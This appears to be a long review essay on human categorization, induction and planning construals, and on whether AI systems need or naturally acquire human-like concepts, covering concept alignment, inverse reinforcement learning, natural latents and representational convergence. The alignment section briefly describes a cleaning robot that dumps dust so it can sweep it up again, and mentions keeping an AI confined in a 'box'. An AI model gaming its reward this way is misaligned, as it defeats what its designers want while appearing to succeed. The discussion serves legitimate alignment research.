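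Rosch and colleagues explain people's preference for middle-level categories with cue validity, the probability that something with a given feature belongs to a category. They add up the cue validities of a category's features and propose that the total is highest at the middle level. The total is lower for general categories because their members have few features in common. It is also lower for specific categories because they share most of their features with neighbouring categories, as kitchen chairs share legs and a seat with other chairs.

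But a true probability can never be higher for the middle level than for a more general one. Every bird is an animal, so something with feathers is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Rosch and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that their measure is not a probability, but they leave its exact form open. A later measure called category utility avoids the problem. It is based on how much better someone can guess a thing's features after learning its category, and it gives more weight to common categories. Very general categories score poorly because they improve few guesses, and very specific ones score poorly because they apply to few things.

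The students treated fish, trees and birds as the middle level, although the researchers had expected trout, oak and eagle, based on anthropologists' studies of plant and animal names. One explanation is that city students know little about trout. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested the effect of knowledge by comparing experts' performance inside and outside their field. Within their field, experts used specific names as often as middle-level names and categorized things equally fast at both levels. So the most useful level depends partly on what a person has learned to notice.

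### From robins to all birds

Suppose you learn that robins have a bone you have never heard of, and you judge how likely it is that all birds have it. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning category-based induction. They ask about unfamiliar properties so that people cannot answer from memory and have to rely on what they know about the categories.

Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed the similarity-coverage model in 1990, which *A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts among the most influential models of such reasoning. It calculates the strength of an argument from two quantities:

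strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is how much the premise category (robins) resembles the conclusion category. Coverage is how well the premise represents the smallest familiar category that includes both, measured as the premise's average similarity to the members of that category. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much a person relies on similarity. If the conclusion is about the whole category, similarity and coverage are the same, so the strength equals the coverage.

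With invented similarities for the same five birds, the coverage of "bird" works out as follows.

| Premise | Robin | Sparrow | Eagle | Goose | Penguin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Penguins | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

In the model, the argument "robins have this property, so all birds have it" has a strength of 0.64, while the same argument from penguins has a strength of 0.44. People also find arguments from typical members more convincing. According to the model, this is because a typical member resembles more of the category.

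The model also explains a common mistake in reasoning. With α = 0.5, the argument "robins have it, so penguins have it" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.42, well below the 0.64 for the conclusion about all birds. But if all birds have the bone, penguins must have it, so the conclusion about all birds cannot be more probable. Osherson and colleagues found that people nevertheless often judge the general argument stronger (their example used ostriches), and called this the inclusion fallacy. In the model, it occurs whenever the bird in the premise resembles the bird in the conclusion less than it resembles birds on average.

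With several premises, the model uses each bird's similarity to the premise it resembles most. Adding penguins to robins raises the coverage of "bird" from 0.64 to 0.80. Adding sparrows instead would raise it only to 0.66, if sparrows resemble the other birds as much as robins do. People likewise find varied evidence more convincing than repetitive evidence when they judge arguments like these, test hypotheses or make diagnoses.

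This account takes the similarities as given and assumes they are the same for every property, but people's judgments change with the property. In 1994 Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found that people preferred to reason from chickens to hawks about anatomy, but from tigers to hawks about behaviour such as when an animal feeds. Hawks resemble chickens in anatomy and tigers in how they hunt. A model with one fixed set of similarities cannot account for both preferences.

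### Explanations and resemblance

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had raised a more basic objection in 1985. Any two things share endless features. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than a tonne and exist on Earth. So saying that a category's members are similar explains little without specifying which features count. Murphy and Medin argued that people use their theories about the world to decide which features count, and that they place a thing in the category that best explains it. A doctor diagnosing measles asks what could have caused the symptoms, as well as counting how many match. Someone who sees a fully dressed guest jump into a swimming pool may conclude that the guest is drunk, although people would not list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

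Experiments show that people will rely on category rather than appearance when they infer properties. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman showed adults sets of three pictures, such as a flamingo, a bat and a blackbird that looked more like the bat than the flamingo. They told the adults one property of the flamingo and a different property of the bat, then asked which property the blackbird had. Adults chose the property of the animal in the same category 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

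The labels in that experiment told people which animals belonged together. In 1989, Lance Rips studied how people categorize without such labels. In one of his stories, a birdlike creature eats plants contaminated by buried chemicals. It loses its feathers, grows a brittle shell and extra legs, and begins to live on nectar, but later has ordinary birdlike young. People judged the creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. They seem to have reasoned that an accident changes how an animal looks without changing what it is. The two judgments should have agreed if people categorized only by overall resemblance.

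In another of Rips's experiments, people considered a round object midway in size between a quarter (a US coin) and a pizza. They judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because a mint makes every quarter the same size. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated this study in 1994 and found the same difference only when participants had to think aloud. When the description added that the object was silver, people based both judgments on resemblance. Having to give reasons may therefore encourage people to use explanations, and quick everyday categorization may rely on resemblance more than Rips's results suggest.

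The two views are partly compatible. Attention weights already allow similarity to change with the task, and a person's theories could set those weights. For example, a person would give more weight to anatomy when reasoning about bones and to diet when reasoning about hunting. *Respects for Similarity* defends a position of this kind, arguing that similarity is flexible but varies systematically, so it can still help explain how people categorize.

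Other results are harder to explain by similarity. If carrots contain some substance, it is natural to conclude that rabbits contain it too, because rabbits eat carrots. The reverse argument is weaker, even though the similarity between carrots and rabbits is the same in both directions. Changing the weights on their features would not explain the difference. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* proposes that people assume the premises are relevant and look for what connects them to the conclusion, which may be a shared feature or a causal story. Judgments from participants in three countries supported both parts of this proposal.

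Nobody has a general method for predicting which connection a person will think of. Some models do this within a single field. They assume, for instance, that species form a family tree and that close relatives share most of their anatomy, then calculate how far a new property is likely to extend across species. But the researcher has to supply the tree. The similarity-coverage model is more general and needs only a table of similarities, but it cannot explain why the similarities are what they are. The views are compatible in principle, but no single theory combines them.

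### Leaving things out of a plan

A person's goals also affect what they represent from moment to moment. A cyclist and a driver crossing the same town need different maps, and neither needs to show every tree. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call a simplified picture of a task a construal. Most earlier theories assumed that people represent the whole task and save effort by considering only some sequences of actions, as a chess player might look only a few moves ahead. Ho and colleagues propose that people also save effort by leaving out parts of the task.

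They tested this with mazes, in which participants moved a dot around obstacles to reach a goal. A construal c is the set of obstacles a person takes into account. The person makes the best plan they can, π_c, as if no other obstacles existed, and then has to carry it out in the real maze. The value of the construal is

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step costs one point until the dot reaches the goal, and later steps count slightly less. A plan that never arrives scores −100.

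Suppose obstacle A blocks the direct route to the goal. The shorter way round A is on the left, but obstacle B blocks it. The way round on the right takes 14 steps, and obstacle C sits in a distant corner. The possibilities then include these:

| Obstacles in the construal | Result in the real maze | U(π_c) | Number of obstacles | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stuck against A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
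| A | Stuck against B | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Arrives in 14 steps | −13 | 2 | −15 |
| A, B and C | Arrives in 14 steps | −13 | 3 | −16 |

The best construal contains A and B. The person never goes near B, but needs to know about it to choose the route on the right. Leaving out C saves a point and changes nothing else. The model chooses construals with some randomness, but with the setting the researchers fixed in advance, it would choose the third row about 22,000 times as often as the fourth.

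In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The result was similar (0.115) when the obstacles disappeared after the first step, which meant people had to plan the whole route in advance.

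To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, the researchers designed four mazes with obstacles like B, which mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route. They also replaced the awareness ratings with a memory test, in which 78 participants saw two possible obstacles and chose which had been in the maze. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were.

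Two further groups dealt with the same mazes without planning. One looked at the mazes for as long as the original participants had, but only had to press a key when a red dot appeared. The other followed a trail of crumbs along routes that the original participants had taken. The researchers then checked whether the model still predicted the planners' answers after controlling for these groups' answers. It did, but the coefficient for awareness ratings fell from 0.175 to 0.054, while the one for memory accuracy fell only from 0.648 to 0.58. Much of the pattern in the awareness ratings could therefore come from seeing the maze or moving through it, so the memory test is the better evidence for planning.

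In another version, people saw only the start, the goal and the central walls, and had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it. They revealed the obstacles in the model's construals more often than the others, and looked at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also compared a refined version of the model, in which people can revise the construal as they plan, with ten alternatives, including distance from the route and two methods of searching through sequences of moves. For each of nine measures, removing this version from the combined statistical model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

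These results show that people's attention resembles the best trade-off, but they don't show how people find it. The researchers' program made a plan for every possible construal, and a maze with seven obstacles has 2^7 = 128 of them. That is far more work than planning once with the full maze, so people must use some shortcut, which Ho and colleagues do not identify.

The mazes also came already divided into obstacles. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which infers what people paid attention to from their behaviour, notes that earlier research on construals used simple tasks like these for experimental control. Someone crossing a crowded room has to divide the scene into chairs, tables and people before they can decide which to ignore. The model skips that step because it is given the objects.

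## The case for giving AI systems human concepts on purpose

A robot that tidies a room also has to divide it into objects. If it represents a half-finished jigsaw as loose cardboard, it may throw the puzzle away even though its owner told it to keep anything valuable. Some researchers conclude that designers should deliberately give AI systems the concepts people use. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early case for this in his 2015 paper "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI".

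According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, an advanced AI system may need to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which "cannot be given an explicit formal definition". Many everyday categories have no clear rule either, yet children learn them, so Sotala suggests copying the way people learn. The paper reviews evidence that the brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If it does, an AI system built on similar mechanisms might form similar concepts without anyone having to define well-being. The models that psychologists fit to category experiments make this more plausible because they use only a few formulas, although the items in those experiments are very simple. The abstract also names obstacles, including the influence of the body and social life on human concepts.

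Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) applies the idea to a worry raised by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012. They discussed controlling an AI system with a rule such as "stay within this lead box here". Since such a rule is hard to define rigorously, they considered telling the system which actions were good and bad and letting it work out the rest. They feared that it would generalize differently from a person because it would not share people's genetic design. Sotala replies that people's answers about what counts as leaving the box have a hidden structure that reflects how they see the situation, and that a system could learn this structure from the answers.

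Sotala would check that the system had learned the human concept by comparing its internal activity with that of human brains, using a method from neuroscience. Researchers scan people who are looking at apples and bananas, and train a classifier to tell from the brain activity which fruit a person is seeing. Then they test the classifier on scans of the same people touching the fruit. If it still does better than chance, the brain activity from seeing a banana and from touching one must share some features.

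In 2011 Shinkareva and colleagues used this method with 12 people, who saw the names and line drawings of tools and dwellings. They trained a classifier on the brain activity that the words evoked in 11 people, then tested it on the activity that the drawings evoked in the remaining person. It reliably distinguished tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12. At the 5% significance level they used, chance would produce fewer than one such success. So people seem to represent these categories in partly similar ways, although a hammer and a house are much easier to tell apart than a violation of someone's rights and an inconvenience.

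Sotala also proposes making this resemblance a goal of training. The system would learn to make predictions, and a classifier fitted to human brain activity would also have to find the right concepts in the system's own activity. As a single quantity for training to reduce, this could be

loss = prediction error + μ × error of the human-trained classifier

where μ sets how much the resemblance counts. A classifier fitted to brain scans cannot take a network's numbers as its input, so researchers would first need a way to translate between the two. Sotala's model for this is a program that places English and Chinese words in one similarity space. When its designers forced known translations to lie close together, other words also ended up near their translations. Sotala reports no experiment that tried the same with brains and machines.

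Even a system that knew exactly what people mean by well-being might not pursue it. Sotala answers that designers would express the system's goals in terms of the shared concepts before releasing it from confinement, and calls this "hacking at the edges" of the problem. Designers could use shared concepts to state the goal, but they would need another method to make the system adopt it.

*AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the summary of a follow-up project, which makes the stronger claim that AI systems must understand human values to respect them, and that this "requires having similar concepts as humans do". Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* gives a reason to expect this close connection. It defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning means an estimate of how much reward a situation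 will lead to. On that definition, a system cannot learn what people value without learning something about how they represent the world.

### Why concepts would have to come first

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Concept Alignment* that concept alignment (agreement between a person and an AI system on the concepts used to describe a situation) has to come before value alignment. They illustrate this with a disagreement between people. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. An adult and a child may both want equal shares and still disagree about whether a division is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Persuading the child to care more about fairness would not resolve the disagreement.

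Machines can likewise use people's words without sharing their concepts. Rane, Bruna and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They also say a self-driving Uber car was in a fatal crash because it had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. If they are right, giving more weight to pedestrians' lives would not have prevented the crash, because the car did not recognize that a pedestrian was there.

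Talking to a system is not enough to rule out such differences. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. People usually understand one another anyway, which Rane, Bruna and colleagues attribute to people's similar bodies and experiences, and to the way they correct misunderstandings in conversation. An AI system has less in common with people, so Rane, Bruna and colleagues want stronger proof that it means the same thing.

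Rane, Bruna and colleagues also doubted in 2024 that standard training provides this proof. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a system's responses and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This changes the system's behaviour, but the researchers considered it unknown whether it encourages human-like concepts at all.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) come to a similar view in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, after reviewing over 100 papers on robotics. They call it "unreasonable to assume that robot and human representations will naturally align", and conclude that researchers must work on the problem explicitly. In one of their examples, a robot gets a reward for the amount of dust it sweeps up. Its best strategy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again, because the reward ignores dust added to the floor. The robot's designers could not have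 expressed what they wanted using only the amount of dust collected.

### Inferring what Alice wants

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn the argument into mathematics. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's rewards (numbers for how good each outcome is to that person) from the person's behaviour. An observer who learns at home that someone dislikes spinach, for example, can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant. The observer uses Bayes' rule:

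P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is the observed path, which lists the situations the person was in and what they did in each. R is a possible set of rewards, and P(R) is how likely the observer thought it was beforehand. The term P(ζ | R) is how likely a person with those rewards would be to take that path, and the observer finds it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps:

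P(ζ | R) = Π π_{R,T}(a_t | s_t)

Here, s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action. T describes what each action leads to, and π is a nearly optimal plan for someone with rewards R in a world that follows T. The standard method uses the true T, so it assumes that people know how their world works.

Rane and colleagues replace the true T with T̃, the person's construal, which is the simplified picture that the person plans with. The observer has to infer it along with the rewards:

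P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she buys fast food. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes she knows too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

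Suppose the observer watches Alice make three trips. She buys fast food on the first two. On the third, she is in another part of town, where she can reach both kinds of place by the street, and she goes to the bakery. Suppose also that people who think they can reach both choose the one they prefer 98% of the time, and that people who think the bakery is out of reach always buy fast food. These figures are invented. The observer starts by considering all four explanations in the table equally likely.

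| Alice prefers | Alice knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of all three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0004 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0192 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.98 = 0.98 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 |

A standard observer considers only the first two rows. It gives the bakery a probability of 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0192), or 2%. An observer that considers all four rows gives it (0.0004 + 0.98) / 1.02, or 96%. The second observer needs varied evidence, though. After the first trip alone, it would have given the bakery a probability of only 34%.

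Rane and colleagues ran both methods in three grid worlds, simple mazes made of squares. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of squares. People could not pass through the dark blue squares in a block, but they could pass through the light blue ones, called notches. The simulated people either understood notches or treated every block as solid, and they preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. Each of these four kinds of person took one path through each maze, for a total of 12 paths.

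When the simulated person understood notches, the two methods did about equally well. They differed most on the person who preferred pink but did not understand notches. This person could reach the pink goal in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

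The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 participants, who answered two true-or-false questions about each simulated person, one about whether the person realized they could walk through notches and one about which goal the person preferred. Participants got the preference right 98% or 99% of the time for three of the simulated people, and 70% of the time for the one who had misled the standard method. Guessing would give 50%.

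Participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. Each correlation covers only four points, one for each simulated person, so the comparison depends heavily on the one difficult case. Participants also learned from the instructions that some people might not notice the notches, and that everyone would choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about someone else's construal once they know it may differ from their own, but not whether they would think of this unprompted. Even with the hint, 30 of the 100 participants got the difficult case wrong.

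The joint method had a similar advantage because the researchers had programmed in both construals. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a real situation has countless more features a person might overlook, and that such a simple model would clearly not be enough there.

### How much a wrong picture can cost

If a system acts on the rewards it has inferred, ignoring construals could make it perform worse. Rane and colleagues limit the possible loss with a formula from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

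loss ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The discount γ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier, and |R|max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch measures how far the person's picture of the world is from the truth. Each action in each situation has a total error, which is the sum of the differences between the true probabilities of what happens next and the person's probabilities. The mismatch is the largest of these totals. If a door always opens but a person thinks it sticks 5% of the time, the probabilities of "opens" and "sticks" each differ by 0.05, so the mismatch is 0.1.

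With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is 0.9 × 1 / 0.1² × 0.1 = 9. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, and a reward of −1 at every step adds up to −10, so no loss can exceed 20. The formula therefore allows a small mistake about one door to cause almost half of the largest possible loss.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be zero if the door leads nowhere useful. Viano and colleagues calculate the exact loss in one case, where an expert heads for a good outcome but slips into a bad one 5% of the time. The learner copies how often the expert ends up in each state. Nobody slips in the learner's own environment, so to match the expert it has to choose the bad outcome on purpose 5% of the time. Its loss is γ / (1 − γ) × mismatch, or 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is a tenth of the formula's limit.

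Both papers describe the bound as tight. The example supports this for the mismatch, since the loss grows in proportion to it, but not for the discount. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the bound rises from 9 to 990, but the loss in the example rises only from 0.9 to 9.9.

The formula gives no useful limit for Alice. She could always enter the unlocked building but believes she never can, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible value. This makes the limit 180, even though no loss can exceed 20. Viano and colleagues proved their result for experts who act in a different environment from the learner, such as someone who demonstrates driving in a different car. Alice acts in the same town that the observer knows, but is mistaken about it. Rane and colleagues apply the result to her situation without a new proof.

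The evidence that ignoring construals does harm therefore comes from the simulated mazes. If the formula carries over, it gives a reassuring guarantee that the possible loss shrinks to zero as the person's picture approaches the truth.

### Whether the observer has to share the concepts

The title of the 2023 paper calls concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, though its more cautious conclusion is that value alignment "may often be impossible" without it. But the mazes show that an observer must be able to model a person's concepts, which is a weaker requirement than sharing them. The observer who understood Alice did not share her picture of the town. It knew that the building was unlocked and considered that she might not know this. If it had adopted her construal, it could still have worked out that she wanted to reach the bakery, but it could not have told her how to get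 there. Similarly, an adult who knows that a child will think the taller glass holds more can avoid an argument by using matching glasses, without giving up the concept of volume.

Arguably, Alice is missing a fact about this building, not a concept, since she knows what an unlocked building is. The same is true of some of Rane and colleagues' practical cases, such as a driver who starts to merge without seeing the car in their blind spot, or people who do not apply for financial support because they have never heard of it. The equations do not distinguish a missing fact from a missing concept, since either one changes T̃. A system could therefore handle all these cases by keeping track of what people know.

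de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, develops this alternative of modelling the person's mind. People care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system has to predict most of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure, which lets a system infer some of them from others. For example, someone who values their health and believes that swimming improves it probably places some value on swimming.

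The best reply for the Princeton group is that an observer can model only the concepts it can represent. An observer that encoded light and dark blue squares identically could not consider that Alice had overlooked the difference. The adult can anticipate the child's mistake because the adult has concepts of both height and volume. On this view, the observer's concepts must be rich enough to reconstruct the person's, but they need not match them.

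Bobu and colleagues define alignment in almost this way. They score a robot's representation by how well a simple formula can recover the human's representation from it:

alignment = −(smallest recovery error) − λ × (number of dimensions the robot uses)

The error is the sum, over all situations, of the squared distances between the human's numbers and the best linear transformation of the robot's numbers. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each dimension of the representation, because irrelevant features can mislead the robot.

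Suppose a person wants a robot to carry coffee efficiently, keep the mug upright and stay away from a laptop. If the robot represents only efficiency and distance from the laptop, it cannot learn to keep the mug upright. Raw camera images contain the angle of the mug, but they have too many dimensions for the robot to learn from a few demonstrations. A robot that used three other numbers would score just as well as one that used the person's three, provided that a linear formula could convert one set into the other.

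This definition would give a higher score to a robot that, like Alice, didn't represent whether buildings are unlocked, even though that robot would be less able to help her. The robot would recover her representation equally well with one dimension fewer. The definition works best when the person already represents everything that matters, and Bobu and colleagues do assume that the human knows the task.

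Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain how an observer would find the right concept among all those it can represent. With 30 features that a person might or might not notice, there are more than a billion possible construals. A few observed actions will fit a great many of them, just as the linguist's evidence fits many meanings of "gavagai". An observer with human-like concepts could start with the construals that people are likely to use. Such concepts would help the system learn from few examples, but they wouldn't be strictly necessary, because designers could instead give it a psychological theory of what people tend to leave out.

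*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also argues on practical grounds that concepts should come first, as a matter of "operational order". It accepts that existing methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work well where people and the system already represent the situation in compatible ways, but it objects to training a system on values where they do not. If this is right, how much deliberate effort designers need depends on how much agreement they can expect to find already.

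## The case that human-like concepts arise without special effort

Some agreement between human and machine concepts has appeared without anyone aiming for it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a program that gives each word a list of numbers by learning to predict which words occur near it in ordinary text. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the result is close to the numbers for "queen". Nobody had labelled the words by royalty or sex, yet the program arranged them roughly as if royalty and sex were each a dimension. The result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the usual procedure excludes the three starting words as answers, and without that rule the closest word is often "king".

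Word2vec learned from text that people wrote, so its success has two possible explanations. It may have found distinctions that any good learner would find, or picked up ones that people had already put into their writing. Either way, its designers did not have to supply them.

### A best way to organise the data

Kaj Sotala suggested in a 2015 post that for a given task and kind of data, there may be an optimal way to organise the data, which learners will tend to discover. An AI system could then end up with human-like concepts even if it worked quite differently from a brain. Jacob Cannell commented that this followed from the meaning of "optimal", because once the goal, data and constraints are fixed, there is only one best solution, apart from different ways of encoding it. He accepted that no learner finds the exact optimum of a realistic problem, but argued that solutions become more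 alike as learners approach it.

Two learners can both come very close to the best possible performance with entirely different categories. Suppose a learner meets four equally common kinds of object, which are black or white and large or small, and can sort them into only two categories. It then has to guess either an object's colour or its size from the category alone. If both questions are equally common, sorting by colour gives 75% correct answers, because the learner is always right about colour and right half the time about size. Sorting by size also gives 75%, and no other division does better. The two sets of categories are unrelated, because an object's colour tells you nothing about its size. If 51% of the questions are about size, sorting by size becomes the single best solution, at 75.5%, but sorting by colour still scores 74.5%.

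Cannell's argument works better for learners with more capacity. A learner with room for four categories can answer every question correctly, and any other learner that does so must also keep both features. The argument is weakest when a tight capacity limit forces learners to choose what to ignore, as it seems to for people.

Even a unique optimum would make AI systems human-like only if people were close to it too. Sotala pointed out that this requires assuming that the same organisation is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. Sotala thought the first assumption was probably false if taken literally. How close the brain has come probably depends on the task. For example, people combine sight and touch in nearly the statistically best way, but evolution has had little time to prepare them for abstract mathematics.

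Cannell replied that the brain's first visual area and the first stage of most image-recognition programs both learn to detect short edges at particular angles. Cannell also described the cortex as a general-purpose learner that starts with random connections and could therefore develop good representations for mathematics as well. Sotala answered that people seem to have specialised abilities for dealing with one another, and that evolution probably tuned the cortex's learning for tasks that mattered to our ancestors. The edge detectors are good evidence for a shared solution at the lowest level of vision, but detecting edges is much simpler than representing concepts such as well-being.

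### Summaries that matter at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, starts from physics instead. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but someone who wants to know how it will affect the rest of the room needs little more than its temperature and pressure. Collisions between molecules magnify small uncertainties about their positions, so other details soon stop being useful for prediction. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that in most physical systems only a few quantities matter far away, and that these are the ones people have concepts for. It also holds that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, treats this last claim as the hypothesis itself.

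Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of the idea a mathematical form. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that someone can observe, and let Λ be a variable in that person's model of the world. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, you can learn nothing more about either part from the other. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either part alone. Suppose you pick two berries from the same bush. You can identify the species of the bush from either berry's colour, and the berries' sizes vary independently. The species is then a natural latent, because you can work it out from either berry and the berries share no other information.

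Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about the berries, and each uses some variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the system's variable if and only if the person's variable is a natural latent. The system's variable has to carry all the information that the berries share, which includes the species. If it is "species plus the size of the first berry", for example, one can still recover the species from it. Conversely, the system's variable could be a complete description of either berry, so the guarantee holds only if each berry alone determines the person's variable.

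If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Knowing the second result leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result. With one flip in each batch, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.92 bits and the guarantee would be useless, so natural latents suit things that can be inferred from many separate observations.

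Strict latents do not always exist. A mother's height and her adult daughter's are related, but if every combination of the two is possible, no informative fact can be worked out with certainty from each height on its own. Real data more often satisfy a looser version of redundancy, in which either part provides as much information about Λ as both parts together. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", argued that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too, but its original proof contained an invalid step. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with help from language models and verified by the proof checker Lean. It guarantees a strict latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. Others have since reduced this factor to 96, which could still turn an error of 0.01 bits into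 0.96 bits, although numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

These theorems show when one mind's concept can be translated into another's, but not that the other mind will represent the concept separately or use it. Wentworth and Lorell expect that it often will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that links the two parts, and a system with limited capacity would tend to use small variables. But they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. The proof also assumes that both minds already agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what to predict about them. Whether human concepts are natural latents is an empirical question.

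The main objection is that what counts as a good summary depends on one's goals. Martín Soto suggests in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), a published conversation with Wentworth, that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared about the position of one particle. Wentworth replies that pressure would still be the natural summary. Someone using measurements of the gas now to predict where that particle will be later could do little better than use temperature, pressure and volume, because the other information does not survive. Wentworth acknowledges that this works only if the two times are far enough apart. Over a very short interval, the particle's current position would matter a great deal.

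Wentworth also accepts that a mind's goals affect which of the available summaries it learns. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees. This concession is significant because even people, who share a world and a kind of brain, can differ in this way. Traditional navigators in Micronesia track a voyage by imagining how a third island, which need not exist, moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. The hypothesis is most convincing for physical concepts, whose traces are everywhere. A concept such as justice may depend more on human instincts and history, which an AI system would have to learn about from people.

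### Do models grow more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with pictures and text corresponding to the shadows.

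Their measure of agreement is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, they find the k items that each model places closest to it, and calculate what share of these the two models have in common. They then average over all items:

overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

With k = 1, the invented person and model in the wasp, bee, butterfly and kite example would score 0.75. Their nearest neighbours match for every item except the butterfly, which is closest to the wasp for the person and to the kite for the model. To compare an image model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then checked whether those neighbours came from the same picture-caption pairs.

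Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on a wider range of tasks represented images more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models, although most of these image models were trained without text. But when the researchers took each of 1,024 items and checked how many of its 10 nearest neighbors were the same in both models, the highest average overlap was only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, and perfect agreement would give 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

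"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit a model that must do more tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions. The first two reasons resemble the advantage of having four categories instead of two in the example with colour and size.

They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealized world. In this world, the learner has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. It does best if the similarity between two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

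PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where PMI stands for pointwise mutual information and P(a, b) is how often the two occur together. If each makes up 1% of observations and the pair makes up 0.1% of all pairs, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, so their PMI is log 10, or 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the frequencies are the same for pictures as for captions. Both learners therefore arrive at the same similarities.

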